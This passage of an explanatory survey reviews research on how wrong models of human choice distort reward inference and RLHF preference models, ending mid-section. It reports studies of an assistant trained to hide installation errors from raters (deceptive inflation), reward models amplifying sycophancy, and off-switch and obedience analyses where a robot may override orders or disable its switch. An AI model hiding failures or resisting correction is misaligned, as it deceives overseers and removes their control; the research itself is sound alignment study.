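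The last row of the table suggests that some of the damage they found comes from the high β and not from leaving out the bias. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues support this. They simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic, and estimated a β for each kind. For the first two biases, using the estimate led to less regret than assuming a β of 1, but for optimism it made no difference. An assistant with the correct model of the bias often did much better than one using the estimate. Estimating β makes the assistant suitably cautious about behaviour it does not understand, but it cannot recover the information that a correct model would extract.

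A designer may not need to model a person's bias exactly. Chan and colleagues found that an assistant that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often inferred rewards much better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, treating someone who ignores everything beyond a few steps as someone who discounts the future heavily, or the reverse.

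Real people's foresight also varies from moment to moment. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking on a simulated highway. A standard method that assumes full foresight correctly predicted 54.9 per cent of actions in the crossing task and 62.9 per cent in the overtaking task. Letting foresight vary with the situation raised these figures to 64.7 and 71.8 per cent. Yet the inferred reward was consistent with the one the standard method had learned, so there is little sign that the better planning model changed the estimate of what people wanted. The experiment did not test whether an assistant using that model would have helped them more.

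### Options the person never considered

A supermarket sells two packets of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, costs more and contains fewer peanuts, and a shopper buys it because it is the only one they noticed. An assistant that thinks they compared both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives this example and studies what happens when an assistant is wrong about the choice set, which is the set of options a person considers.

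They distinguish five classes of error. The letter in each name shows whether the person considered the best option available in either set. The number shows whether the assistant leaves out options the person considered (1), adds options the person did not consider (2), or does both (3).

| Class | Assistant's error | Did the person consider the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | leaves options out | yes | 0.04 |
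| A2 | adds options | yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | does both | yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | adds options | no | 0.228 |
| B3 | does both | no | 2.059 |

There is no B1, because an assistant that only leaves options out cannot include a best option that the person missed. The researchers also excluded cases where the person does something the assistant thought impossible, because the assistant should then notice its error and fall back on a safe policy.

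Freedman and colleagues generated 24 pairs of choice sets for each class in gridworlds with patches of lava. The simulated person demonstrated the best path in their own set, and the assistant inferred how much they cared about avoiding lava and finishing quickly. Median regret was zero in every class because the assistant's beliefs usually changed too little to alter its best policy. Leaving options out tended to make the assistant overconfident, and adding them tended to make it underconfident, though class B3 showed no clear tendency.

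The high average for B3 comes from a few cases with very high regret. The worst had a regret of 24.7, half the total for all 24 cases. With so few cases, the average is very uncertain, but the largest regret in classes A3 and B2 was below 2.

#### Why some errors cancel on average

This experiment measures regret against an assistant that knows the person's choice set but can still be wrong about the reward. An assistant that assumes the wrong choice set may happen to end up with more accurate beliefs about the reward, which makes its regret negative.

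Freedman and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, these gains and losses cancel exactly. Suppose a person would choose soup from either of two menus, one short and one long. If the person has the short menu but the assistant assumes the long one, the assistant's regret is the reward it would earn after reasoning from the short menu minus the reward it earns after reasoning from the long one. Swapping the menus changes the sign of the regret but not its size, so the average is zero if both cases are equally likely. This is why A1 and A2 have opposite values in the table.

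The theorem gives designers only limited reassurance, because they do not choose menus at random. An assistant that lists every possible action will consistently assume that people considered more options than they did. The theorem also applies only if the person makes the same choice from both menus, so it does not cover the shopper who would have bought the cheaper peanuts if they had noticed them.

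#### How an assistant learns the opposite

In class B3, the assistant can conclude that the person wants what they are trying to avoid. Suppose a person dislikes lava but knows of only two paths, which cross 9 and 10 squares of it, and takes the path with 9. The assistant considers two possibilities, that each square is worth −1 or +1 to the person, with equal priors and a β of 1.

| Paths the assistant thinks they considered | Probability that they dislike lava |
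|---|---|
| 9 and 10 squares (correct) | 0.73 |
| 8, 9 and 10 squares (B2) | 0.50 |
| 8 and 9 squares (B3) | 0.27 |

In the last row, the chosen path is the worst on the assistant's list, so the assistant takes the choice as evidence that the person likes lava. Adding the path with 10 squares to the list shows that the person could have done worse.

This is why Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, which makes class A2 more likely and B3 less likely. But a larger set can include attractive options that the person never noticed. If the path with 8 squares crossed only 4, the probability that the person dislikes lava would be 0.02 in the B2 row. Adding options helps if the person considered them but may do harm otherwise.

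The researchers also tested a plausible human bias. The assistant treated reaching the goal square as one consideration among several, but the simulated person assumed that a path had to end at the "goal". The person therefore ignored a path that avoided the lava and demonstrated a long one that crossed some lava to reach the goal. The assistant inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free path. Its beliefs became less certain than they should have been, and its regret was 0.666, so this error changed its actions. The result comes from a single gridworld built to show the problem.

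More recent work studies related gaps between what people consider and what the assistant thinks they consider. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a person's choice between two answers as a measurement filtered by their attention. The assistant sees how often people choose each answer, but it should learn how they would judge the answers after considering all the relevant information. A person may also know more than the assistant. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) point out that medical records may omit something a doctor saw, so that a sensible treatment looks like a mistake. Their method looks for the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make the doctor's actions look optimal. This could help a designer decide whether to suspect the records before assuming the doctor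 is biased.

### Mistaking ordinary behaviour for teaching

People who know that an assistant is learning from them may try to make their goals clear. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, call someone who does this *pedagogic*, and someone who simply pursues the goal *literal*. Suppose a robot has to learn whether people may walk on the grass, and starts out thinking that the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden. If it is allowed, a literal person uses the grass half the time and the pavement half the time, while a pedagogic person always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. When the robot sees someone walk on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is forbidden with a probability of 2/3 if it assumes the person is literal, and with a probability of 1 if it assumes the person is pedagogic.

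Milli and Dragan proved that when a person and a robot share a payoff, the four possible pairings always rank in the same order, with ties allowed. From best to worst, they are:

- a pedagogic person with a robot that expects teaching
- a pedagogic person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
- a literal person with a robot that expects literal behaviour
- a literal person with a robot that expects teaching.

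The proof compares neighbouring pairs. The top and bottom comparisons hold because a robot does at least as well with the right model of the person as with the wrong one. The middle one holds because a pedagogic person is defined as someone whose behaviour works at least as well as literal behaviour when the robot expects literal behaviour.

Milli and Dragan conclude that expecting literal behaviour is safer, but the theorem ranks the final payoffs and does not compare how much each mistake lowers them. A pedagogic person is more helpful to begin with, which raises the payoff even when the robot misunderstands them.

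The block-building task from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac shows the difference between literal and pedagogic people. To build shape X, a person has to place the next block at the side, but to build shape Y, they can place it at the side or on top. Suppose a quarter of people want X and the rest want Y. Literal people who want Y use both placements equally often, while pedagogic people who want Y always place the block on top.

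| Person | Robot expects | Share of correct shapes |
|---|---|---|
| pedagogic | teaching | 100% |
| pedagogic | literal behaviour | 75% |
| literal | literal behaviour | 75% |
| literal | teaching | 62.5% |

The order agrees with the theorem, but mistaking pedagogic people for literal ones lowers the share of correct shapes by 25 percentage points, while the opposite mistake lowers it by 12.5. If half of people wanted each shape, both robots would respond identically to each placement, and neither mistake would lower the share. Which mistake does more damage therefore depends on the task and the robot's initial beliefs.

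Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, writing partly in response to Milli and Dragan, argue that people have more control over a robot that expects them to teach, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In the example, a robot that expects literal behaviour builds Y whatever the person does, so a person who wants X has no way to correct it. If the person places a block at the side, the robot adds one on top, and if the person places a block on top, the robot adds one at the side.

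#### What happened with real people

Milli and Dragan also tested the assumptions on data from 60 people who moved through a gridworld with three colours of tile. Each colour was either safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible reward functions. The original experimenters told one group that another person would learn from their path and offered them a bonus based on how well the learner did. The other group earned points only for their own moves.

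The robot that expected teaching did worst when people were not teaching, as the theorem predicts. But it also did slightly worse than the other robot when people were teaching, though that difference was not statistically significant. The experiment measured how often the robot identified the right reward function, not what it would have lost by acting on the wrong one.

One explanation is that people vary in how they teach. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. At 90 per cent, the robot that expected teaching would still have been more accurate than the other one, so real people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

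A more realistic model, which mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour, predicted people's moves much better, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring their rewards. Milli and Dragan also constructed an example with nine observations in which one model gives the observed actions four times the probability that another does, but gives the true goals a lower probability (0.125 against 0.148). This happens because the assistant also wrongly assumes that two goals are equally common, when six of the nine observations come from people with the second goal, and the less accurate model happens to compensate for this error. Improving one part of the assistant's model can therefore make its inferences worse if another part is still wrong.

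### Reading too much into an action

The studies measure different things, so their numbers cannot rank the four kinds of error. But in most of the harmful cases, the assistant reads too much into what a person did. It assumes that the person chose more carefully, looked further ahead or compared more options than they did, or that they meant to send a message when they didn't. An assistant can become confident of the wrong goal if it thinks a person rejected an option they never saw, such as the distant reward for the walker on the frozen lake or the cheaper peanuts for the shopper. An assistant that expects too little of people usually stays uncertain, which does less harm if it can ask them. There are exceptions, such as the robot that ignores a signal from a person trying to teach it and builds the wrong shape.

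Assuming that people act noisily protects the assistant from only some of these errors. The assistant can still fail in the long run if the best action is not the person's most frequent one, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) also points out. The walker goes down every time, so a low β can keep the assistant cautious for a while, but the assistant still cannot learn that the top reward is better.

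## Errors in the preference models used to train language-model assistants

Developers often train chat assistants on people's judgements of their answers. A rater reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A second neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores account for the raters' picks, and the developers then steer the assistant towards answers with high scores. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, contains a human model, which is usually the Bradley-Terry formula:

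P(rater prefers y1 to y2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y1) − r(y2)]))

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with β set to 1. If one answer is worth 1 more than the other, the rater picks it 73 per cent of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) lists assumptions that lead to the formula: every answer has a single fixed value, each rater misjudges that value by some amount, and the difference between the rater's errors on the two answers follows a logistic distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has heavier tails.

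Real raters may violate all of these assumptions. Whether a violation changes the assistant's answers depends partly on how the developers use the scores. In *best-of-n* selection, the assistant drafts n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Alternatively, developers retrain the assistant to earn higher scores and penalize it for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the assistant as it was before this training.

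### When only the order of the scores matters

The *link function* turns a difference in reward into a probability. If the difference between a rater's misjudgements of two answers follows a standard normal distribution instead of a logistic one, raters pick an answer that is better by 1 about 84 per cent of the time, and one that is better by 2 about 97.7 per cent of the time. A reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula would estimate the differences as 1.67 and 3.76 instead of 1 and 2.

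This mistake doesn't necessarily change which answer best-of-n selection picks. Sun and colleagues point out that if the learned reward is an increasing function of the true one, both rank the answers in the same order, a property they call *order consistency*. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the effect of best-of-n on the assistant's behaviour depends only on how each answer ranks among the possible drafts. Changing the scores without changing their order therefore has no effect.

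With enough data, a wrong link function still preserves the order of the answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), includes a short proof of a result that helps explain why. Suppose there are unlimited comparisons between answers drawn from one pool, and the reward model can give each answer any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted win rate for each answer against the pool equals the answer's actual win rate. Since the predicted rate rises with the score, answers with higher win rates get higher scores. If raters follow any increasing link function, a better answer is more likely than a worse one to beat any given rival, so it has a higher win rate and gets a higher score.

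This argument fails if different answers are compared with different alternatives. Suppose that four answers are worth 0, 1, 2 and 2.1, and that raters with normally distributed errors compare only three pairs: 2 with 0, 1 with 0, and 2.1 with 1. The Bradley-Terry formula turns their choices into score differences of 3.76, 1.67 and 1.85. If the answer worth 0 scores 0, the answer worth 2 scores 3.76 and the answer worth 2.1 scores only 1.67 + 1.85 = 3.52, so best-of-n returns the answer worth 2 instead of the better one. According to Sun and colleagues, each answer in real data usually appears in only one comparison, and the reward model has to infer how it compares with other answers from similarities between texts.

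Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee for any reward model that agrees closely enough with the raters' choices, but it requires very reliable raters. Raters have to pick the better answer at least 97 per cent of the time on nearly all pairs to guarantee that the model orders 80 per cent of pairs correctly, minus two allowances for error. In the paper's example, where raters have β = 1 and the answers' values have a standard deviation of 1, raters are right only 67.5 per cent of the time.

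### When the size of the reward matters

If developers retrain the assistant with a penalty for leaving the reference model, the ideal result is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(κ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, κ sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to π_ref, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The size of the reward now affects how often the assistant gives each answer.

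For example, suppose the reference model gives a careful answer 10 per cent of the time and a glib one otherwise. The careful answer is worth 2, the glib one 0, and κ is 1. The last column gives the quantity the developers are trying to maximise, the average true reward minus the penalty.

| Reward used in training | Value of careful answer | Share of careful answers | True reward minus penalty |
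|---|---|---|---|
| none (reference model) | – | 10% | 0.20 |
| correct | 2 | 45% | 0.49 |
| Bradley-Terry, raters with normal errors | 3.76 | 83% | 0.19 |

The wrong link function cancels the whole benefit of training, as the developers measure it. The assistant gives more careful answers than it would with the correct reward, so the loss comes entirely from moving too far from the reference model. This loss matters only if the penalty for moving away from that model reflects a real concern, such as protecting abilities that the raters did not test.

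Most of this error is in the scale, so lowering κ to 0.6 reduces the share of careful answers to 51 per cent and brings the final score back to 0.49. But no single κ is right for every prompt, because the wrong link function multiplies a difference of 1 by 1.67 and a difference of 2 by 1.88.

The size of the inferred differences also matters when one choice has to serve many prompts. Suppose a developer must make the assistant either always brief or always detailed. Brief answers are better by 1 on 78 per cent of prompts, and detailed answers are better by 3 on the rest, so brief answers are better by 0.12 on average. If the raters' errors are normally distributed, the Bradley-Terry formula gives differences of 1.67 and 6.61, which make detailed answers look better by 0.15 on average. The developer therefore picks the wrong style, even though the reward model ranks the two styles correctly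 on every prompt.

#### Learning without a known link function

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) avoids choosing a link function. Its algorithm makes a small random change to the assistant's parameters. Raters then compare a batch of results from the old version with a batch from the new one several times, and a majority vote determines the winner. If the new version wins, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change; otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction. The convergence proof assumes that the link function is smooth, increasing and symmetric, but doesn't require knowing its formula.

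The batches are necessary because a policy that is better on average can lose most single comparisons. Suppose the old policy always scores 0, while the new one scores −1 on 60 per cent of tasks and 2 on the rest, for an average of 0.2. Raters who almost always recognise the better result will prefer the old policy about 60 per cent of the time. In batches of 100, the new policy has the higher average about nine times in ten. But few people could judge 100 results at once, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not accurately combine the results of a large batch. Part of their bound on the remaining error shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of comparisons per step, so making that part ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many comparisons.

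### Preferences that no single reward explains

So far, every answer has had one value that determines how often it beats the others. Shapira and colleagues give an example in which no set of values can match the raters' preferences. A user holds a false belief, answers a and b agree with it, and answers c and d correct it. The table shows how often raters prefer the answer in each row to the answer in each column. The win rate is how often an answer beats one drawn from the reference model, where comparing an answer with itself counts as half a win.

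| Answer | Share of drafts | vs a | vs b | vs c | vs d | Win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (agrees) | 10% | – | 49.1% | 41.4% | 12.6% | 43.2% | −0.274 |
| b (agrees) | 50% | 50.9% | – | 35.6% | 98.0% | 50.6% | 0.024 |
| c (corrects) | 30% | 58.6% | 64.4% | – | 5.6% | 53.6% | 0.145 |
| d (corrects) | 10% | 87.4% | 2.0% | 94.4% | – | 43.1% | −0.281 |

Raters prefer d to c 94.4 per cent of the time, yet the fitted reward ranks c first and d last. This happens because raters nearly always prefer b to d, and half of the drafts are b. If the assistant drafts all four answers and returns the one with the highest score, it returns c.

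Answer c is not obviously the wrong choice. Most raters prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, so whichever answer the assistant gives, most raters would prefer another. The more serious problem is that the winner depends on how common each answer is among the drafts. If each answer made up a quarter of the drafts, b would have the highest win rate, at 58.6 per cent, and the assistant would endorse the user's false belief, even though the raters' preferences had not changed.

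Adding paraphrases of an answer can have the same effect, because each paraphrase competes as a separate answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, although someone still has to define "close". They also describe *Nash learning*, which uses no scores and seeks a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average. In this example, the mixture is 42 per cent b, 45 per cent c and 13 per cent d, however common each answer is among the drafts. The assistant would still endorse the false belief 42 per cent of the time, because many raters prefer that answer.

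#### A bias that fits the formula perfectly

Developers can detect the problem in the four-answer example because the fitted reward predicts that raters will prefer c to d about 60 per cent of the time, and they do so only 5.6 per cent of the time. A bias that all raters share may not be detectable this way. Suppose that raters add 1 to the value of any answer that agrees with the user. Their choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, but with rewards that include the extra 1, so more comparisons between the same answers would not reveal the bias. As with the tea that was nearer than the coffee, the bias reverses the order when the correct answer disagrees with the user and is better than the agreeing answer by less than 1.

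Shapira and colleagues looked for such a tilt in three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. For each prompt that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. The tilt predicted how best-of-n selection would change the assistant's choices. As n increased, agreement became more common on these prompts and less common on the others.

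The researchers produced the two sets of answers by giving a language model different instructions, so the reward models may have been responding partly to differences in tone. Companies also often use much larger reward models than these. The four-answer example is another reason for caution about the cause, because its raters favour agreement on average, by 0.316 on the reward scale, while the fitted reward favours correction by 0.066. Shapira and colleagues prove that the fitted reward must favour the same kind of answer as the raters if the raters' average preference is large enough compared with the reward model's errors in predicting their choices.

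### Averaging raters who want different things

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's income. The paper shows that the fitted reward then ranks answers by their average win rate, a voting rule called the *Borda count*.

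In their example, an assistant advises students on college admissions, and 80 per cent of the students who rate its answers come from high-income families. The raters decide whether an answer should mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. Suppose that mentioning the grant is worth 10 to a low-income student and −1 to a high-income one. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1, or 1.2, so an assistant that maximises average value should mention it.

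Suppose also that each student follows the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. High-income students prefer the answer that mentions the grant 27 per cent of the time and low-income students almost always prefer it, so the overall rate is 41.5 per cent. The reward model therefore assigns a value of −0.34 to mentioning the grant, and the assistant leaves it out. The formula is correct for each student but wrong for the group, because it is fitted with a single reward function for all of them.

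If every student had valued the information at −0.34, the pooled comparisons would have been the same, and leaving the grant out would have been right. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can distinguish the two cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that this problem arises with any link function that isn't a straight line, because how strongly people feel can't then be determined from the pooled comparisons. Under some further assumptions, researchers can recover the different types of rater if they collect two comparisons from each person and record which pairs came from the same person.

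Averaging is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, as ordinary noise might. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet this condition, because nearly all the variation concerns one answer. The researchers also show that the ranking can be wrong even when, in every pair, most raters prefer the answer with the higher average value, because win rates depend on the size of each majority too.

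Some people would not call leaving out the grant information an error, since most of the raters preferred answers without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers have to decide whose interests count, and how much, before they can say whether the human model led to the wrong choice.

#### Mixed instructions

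Hidden context can also come from the developers. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others had chosen the less harmful one. They trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested the models on prompts written to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer and on ordinary questions about which answer was more helpful.

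| Training data | Scores the harmful answer higher | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the third row scored the harmful answer higher on a quarter of the trick prompts. Harmful answers are often rated as helpful, and the model had no information about which standard a rater had applied. For the last row, the researchers trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then used a value near the bottom of the range as a cautious score. An answer that some raters would like and others would strongly reject has a wide range, so its cautious score is low. This method almost halved the share of harmful choices, with a small loss of accuracy about helpfulness.

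Sometimes there is one right standard, and the sources of feedback depart from it in different ways. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a comparison from each of M sources in each of K rounds. Each source's probability of preferring one option differs from the ideal by a total of at most ω over all the rounds. If the learner treats every source as unbiased, its regret can grow like ω√K in the worst case. Weighting the comparisons to limit the effect of bias keeps regret to about √(K/M) + ω. With 10,000 rounds, four sources and ω = 20, these expressions equal 2,000 and 70, although both leave out constants and logarithmic factors. This method would not help the low-income students, because it assumes there is only one objective to learn.

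### Raters who see only part of the work

An assistant that browses the web or runs software does much of its work out of the rater's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models raters who see only a record of the work, form a belief about what happened, and choose based on how valuable they expect the work to be. A reward model trained as if these raters saw everything learns how good the work looks to them.

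One example is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a successful installation is worth 7, a failure with a visible error −5, a failure with a hidden error −6, and not trying 0. The log is empty if the assistant hides an error or doesn't try. Raters who see an empty log assign probability q to a hidden failure, so they value the log at −6q.

| Chance of success | q | Apparent value: install openly | Apparent value: hide errors | Apparent value: don't try | Trained assistant | Best action |
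|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 | hides errors | install openly |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −5.4 | installs openly | install openly |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | −3.8 | −4.2 | −5.4 | installs openly | don't try |

In the first row, hiding errors is really worth 0.5, so the mistake loses 0.5. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the assistant makes raters overestimate its work. In the last row, suspicious raters lead the assistant to attempt an installation that will probably fail, which loses 3.8. This is *overjustification*, in which the assistant gives up real value to stop raters from underestimating it. In the second row, the raters' beliefs are just as incomplete, but the assistant still chooses correctly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the record depends only on what happened, and training leads to a suboptimal policy and rules out every optimal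 one, the result must involve deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

Like the shopper who overlooked the cheaper peanuts, raters see only part of the situation. The assistant had no influence over what the shopper noticed, but training rewards it for changing what raters see. Training can therefore favour the behaviour that raters misjudge most.

Lang and colleagues then gave the learning algorithm the correct model of the raters' beliefs and tested it in four simulated cases where ordinary training had failed. The assistant took the best action in three of them, though they attribute one of these successes to luck. In the fourth, which had the same probabilities as the first row of the table, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same to raters whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors, so the algorithm cannot learn from their choices whether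 they would value the two differently.

When the comparisons contain enough information to identify what raters want, a small error in modelling their beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred values. But developers would need to know what raters believe about everything they can't see, and people rarely form such complete beliefs about a complex task. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only what raters expect about the features they care about. Developers could also pay for a full inspection of some of the work, or let raters question the assistant about it.

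### What language models assume about people

A language model may also interpret a user's behaviour using its own assumptions about how people choose. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared the output of several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, with a large data set of human decisions. When the models predicted or simulated people's choices, the results were more rational than the choices people made.

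An assistant that expects users to choose more carefully than they do will read too much into their actions. If a user turns down a good offer because they misread it, the assistant may conclude that they did not want what was offered.

Human raters may fail to correct a model that expects people to act rationally, because people tend to expect this of others too. Liu and colleagues found that the inferences language models drew from other people's choices were highly correlated with the inferences people drew. A rater who checks the assistant's interpretation of a user may therefore make the same mistake as the assistant and approve the interpretation.

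The models in that study date from 2024, and current ones may behave differently. In a working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested many language models on experiments designed by psychologists and economists to reveal human biases. The more advanced models answered more like people in tasks about preferences, while advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. These tests concern the models' own choices, and a model that chooses as people do might still overestimate how rational its users are.

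## Errors that change whether the assistant defers to the person

An assistant's human model affects both what it thinks the person wants and whether it acts on its own judgement or leaves the decision to them. An assistant that underestimates people's rationality may therefore reject their corrections.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, reduce this choice to a single decision. A robot is considering an action worth u to the person. The person knows u, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. Let π(u) be the probability that the person allows an action worth u. The robot does best by waiting when

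E[π(u) u] > max(E[u], 0)

A perfectly rational person allows every action with a positive u and blocks every action with a negative one. Waiting for that person's decision keeps all the good outcomes and removes all the bad ones, so in expectation it is never worse than acting or switching off, however sure the robot is that the action is good. If someone pressed the switch at random, π would be the same for every u, and waiting could never beat the better of acting and switching off. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch only if the person's decision reveals something about u.

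### How reliable the person has to be

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, describe an unreliable person by the probability p that they make the right decision. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −2 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.1 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows a good action with probability p and a harmful one with probability 1 − p, so waiting is worth

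0.7p − 0.6(1 − p) = 1.3p − 0.6

Waiting is better when p is above 0.54. A robot that assumes p is 0.7 when it is really 0.99 still waits, so the error doesn't change its decision. A robot that assumes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.6 acts at once and earns 0.10 instead of 0.18.

The same threshold determines whether the robot would accept a refusal it could ignore. After a refusal, going ahead has a positive expected value only if 0.7(1 − p) > 0.6p, which again means p must be below 0.54.

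A second, more confident robot believes the action is good with probability 0.95 and harmful with probability 0.05, so acting at once is worth 0.85.

| Chance that the person decides correctly | First robot: value of waiting, and best choice | Confident robot: value of waiting, and best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05, act | 0.43, act |
| 0.6 | 0.18, wait | 0.53, act |
| 0.7 | 0.31, wait | 0.64, act |
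| 0.9 | 0.57, wait | 0.85 (just below acting), act |
| 0.99 | 0.69, wait | 0.94, wait |

The confident robot's threshold is 0.90, so mistaking 0.99 for 0.7 now changes its choice. In general, let G be the probability that the action is good multiplied by the gain, and L the probability that it is harmful multiplied by the loss. The person has to be right with a probability above

max(G, L) / (G + L)

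This threshold is never less than one half, and it approaches 1 as the robot becomes certain that the action is good or certain that it is harmful. If the action in the example were equally likely to be good or harmful, acting would be worth −0.5 and the threshold would be 0.67. A robot that underestimated the person would then switch itself off, which would make it useless but not dangerous.

If the confident robot is right about the probabilities, it loses little by overriding a good judge, since even a perfect judge would save it only 0.10. It can lose more by trusting a poor judge, because waiting for someone with a p of 0.6 gives up 0.32. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

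A robot with unjustified confidence may act when waiting would be better, even if it knows p exactly. Suppose p is 0.8 and the correct probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, but the robot believes they are 0.95 and 0.05. It acts at once and earns 0.10 on average, when waiting would earn 0.44. Making the robot as uncertain as possible would not solve this, because it also has to choose which action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

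Waiting can also take up the person's time. If this lowers the payoff by 0.1, the confident robot gains nothing by consulting even a perfect judge. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when communication lowers the payoff, a robot that is certain what the person wants never defers, even if the person is perfectly rational.

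#### Which mistakes the person makes

The value of waiting depends on more than how often a person decides correctly overall. Each of the three people below is right about the first robot's proposals 70 per cent of the time.

| Person | Allows good actions | Blocks harmful actions | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| equally accurate about both | 70% | 70% | 0.31 |
| approves everything | 100% | 0% | 0.10 |
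| cautious | 57% | 100% | 0.40 |

An assistant gains nothing by waiting for approval from someone who approves everything. A designer who measures only this person's overall accuracy would overestimate the protection they provide.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake (their β measures unreliability, the reverse of the β used here). Such a person blocks the action worth −2 more reliably than they allow the one worth +1. The first robot should therefore wait whenever β is above about 0.11, while the confident robot should wait only when β is above about 2.2. A designer who is unsure whether β is 1 or 3 needs to find out only for the confident robot, because the first robot should wait in either case.

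If the robot's belief about u is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best option is

σ² E[π′(u)] − |μ| P(override)

Here π′(u) is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as u rises, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the person's information, which is zero if the robot has no uncertainty or if approval does not depend on u. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides happened at random.

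The result also assumes that the robot has no other way to learn u. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, use that source, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of such a source as a third condition for deference, alongside a well-calibrated robot and a sufficiently rational person.

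### When disobeying an order helps

In the off-switch game, the person judges one proposal. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a person who gives a new order each round, which the robot can follow or ignore. If the person is perfectly rational, the best robot always obeys. If not, a robot with a correct model of the person can do better than always obeying by combining the latest order with earlier ones. For example, someone who orders tea on nine mornings and coffee on the tenth may have misspoken.

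As this robot learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. Its eventual advantage over a blindly obedient robot is larger when the person is less reliable, but the robot also takes longer to learn from such a person.

A wrong β can change whether the robot obeys. Suppose a robot is initially 75 per cent sure that someone wants coffee, and they order tea. If the right drink is worth 1 more than the wrong one, then at β = 2 the robot becomes 71 per cent sure that they want tea, so it obeys. At β = 1 it becomes only 48 per cent sure, and it serves coffee. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using maximum likelihood avoids this problem, because a wrong β then changes only the scale of its estimated reward. This robot serves tea in both cases, but it ignores its initial beliefs even when they are reliable.

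#### Missing and superfluous features

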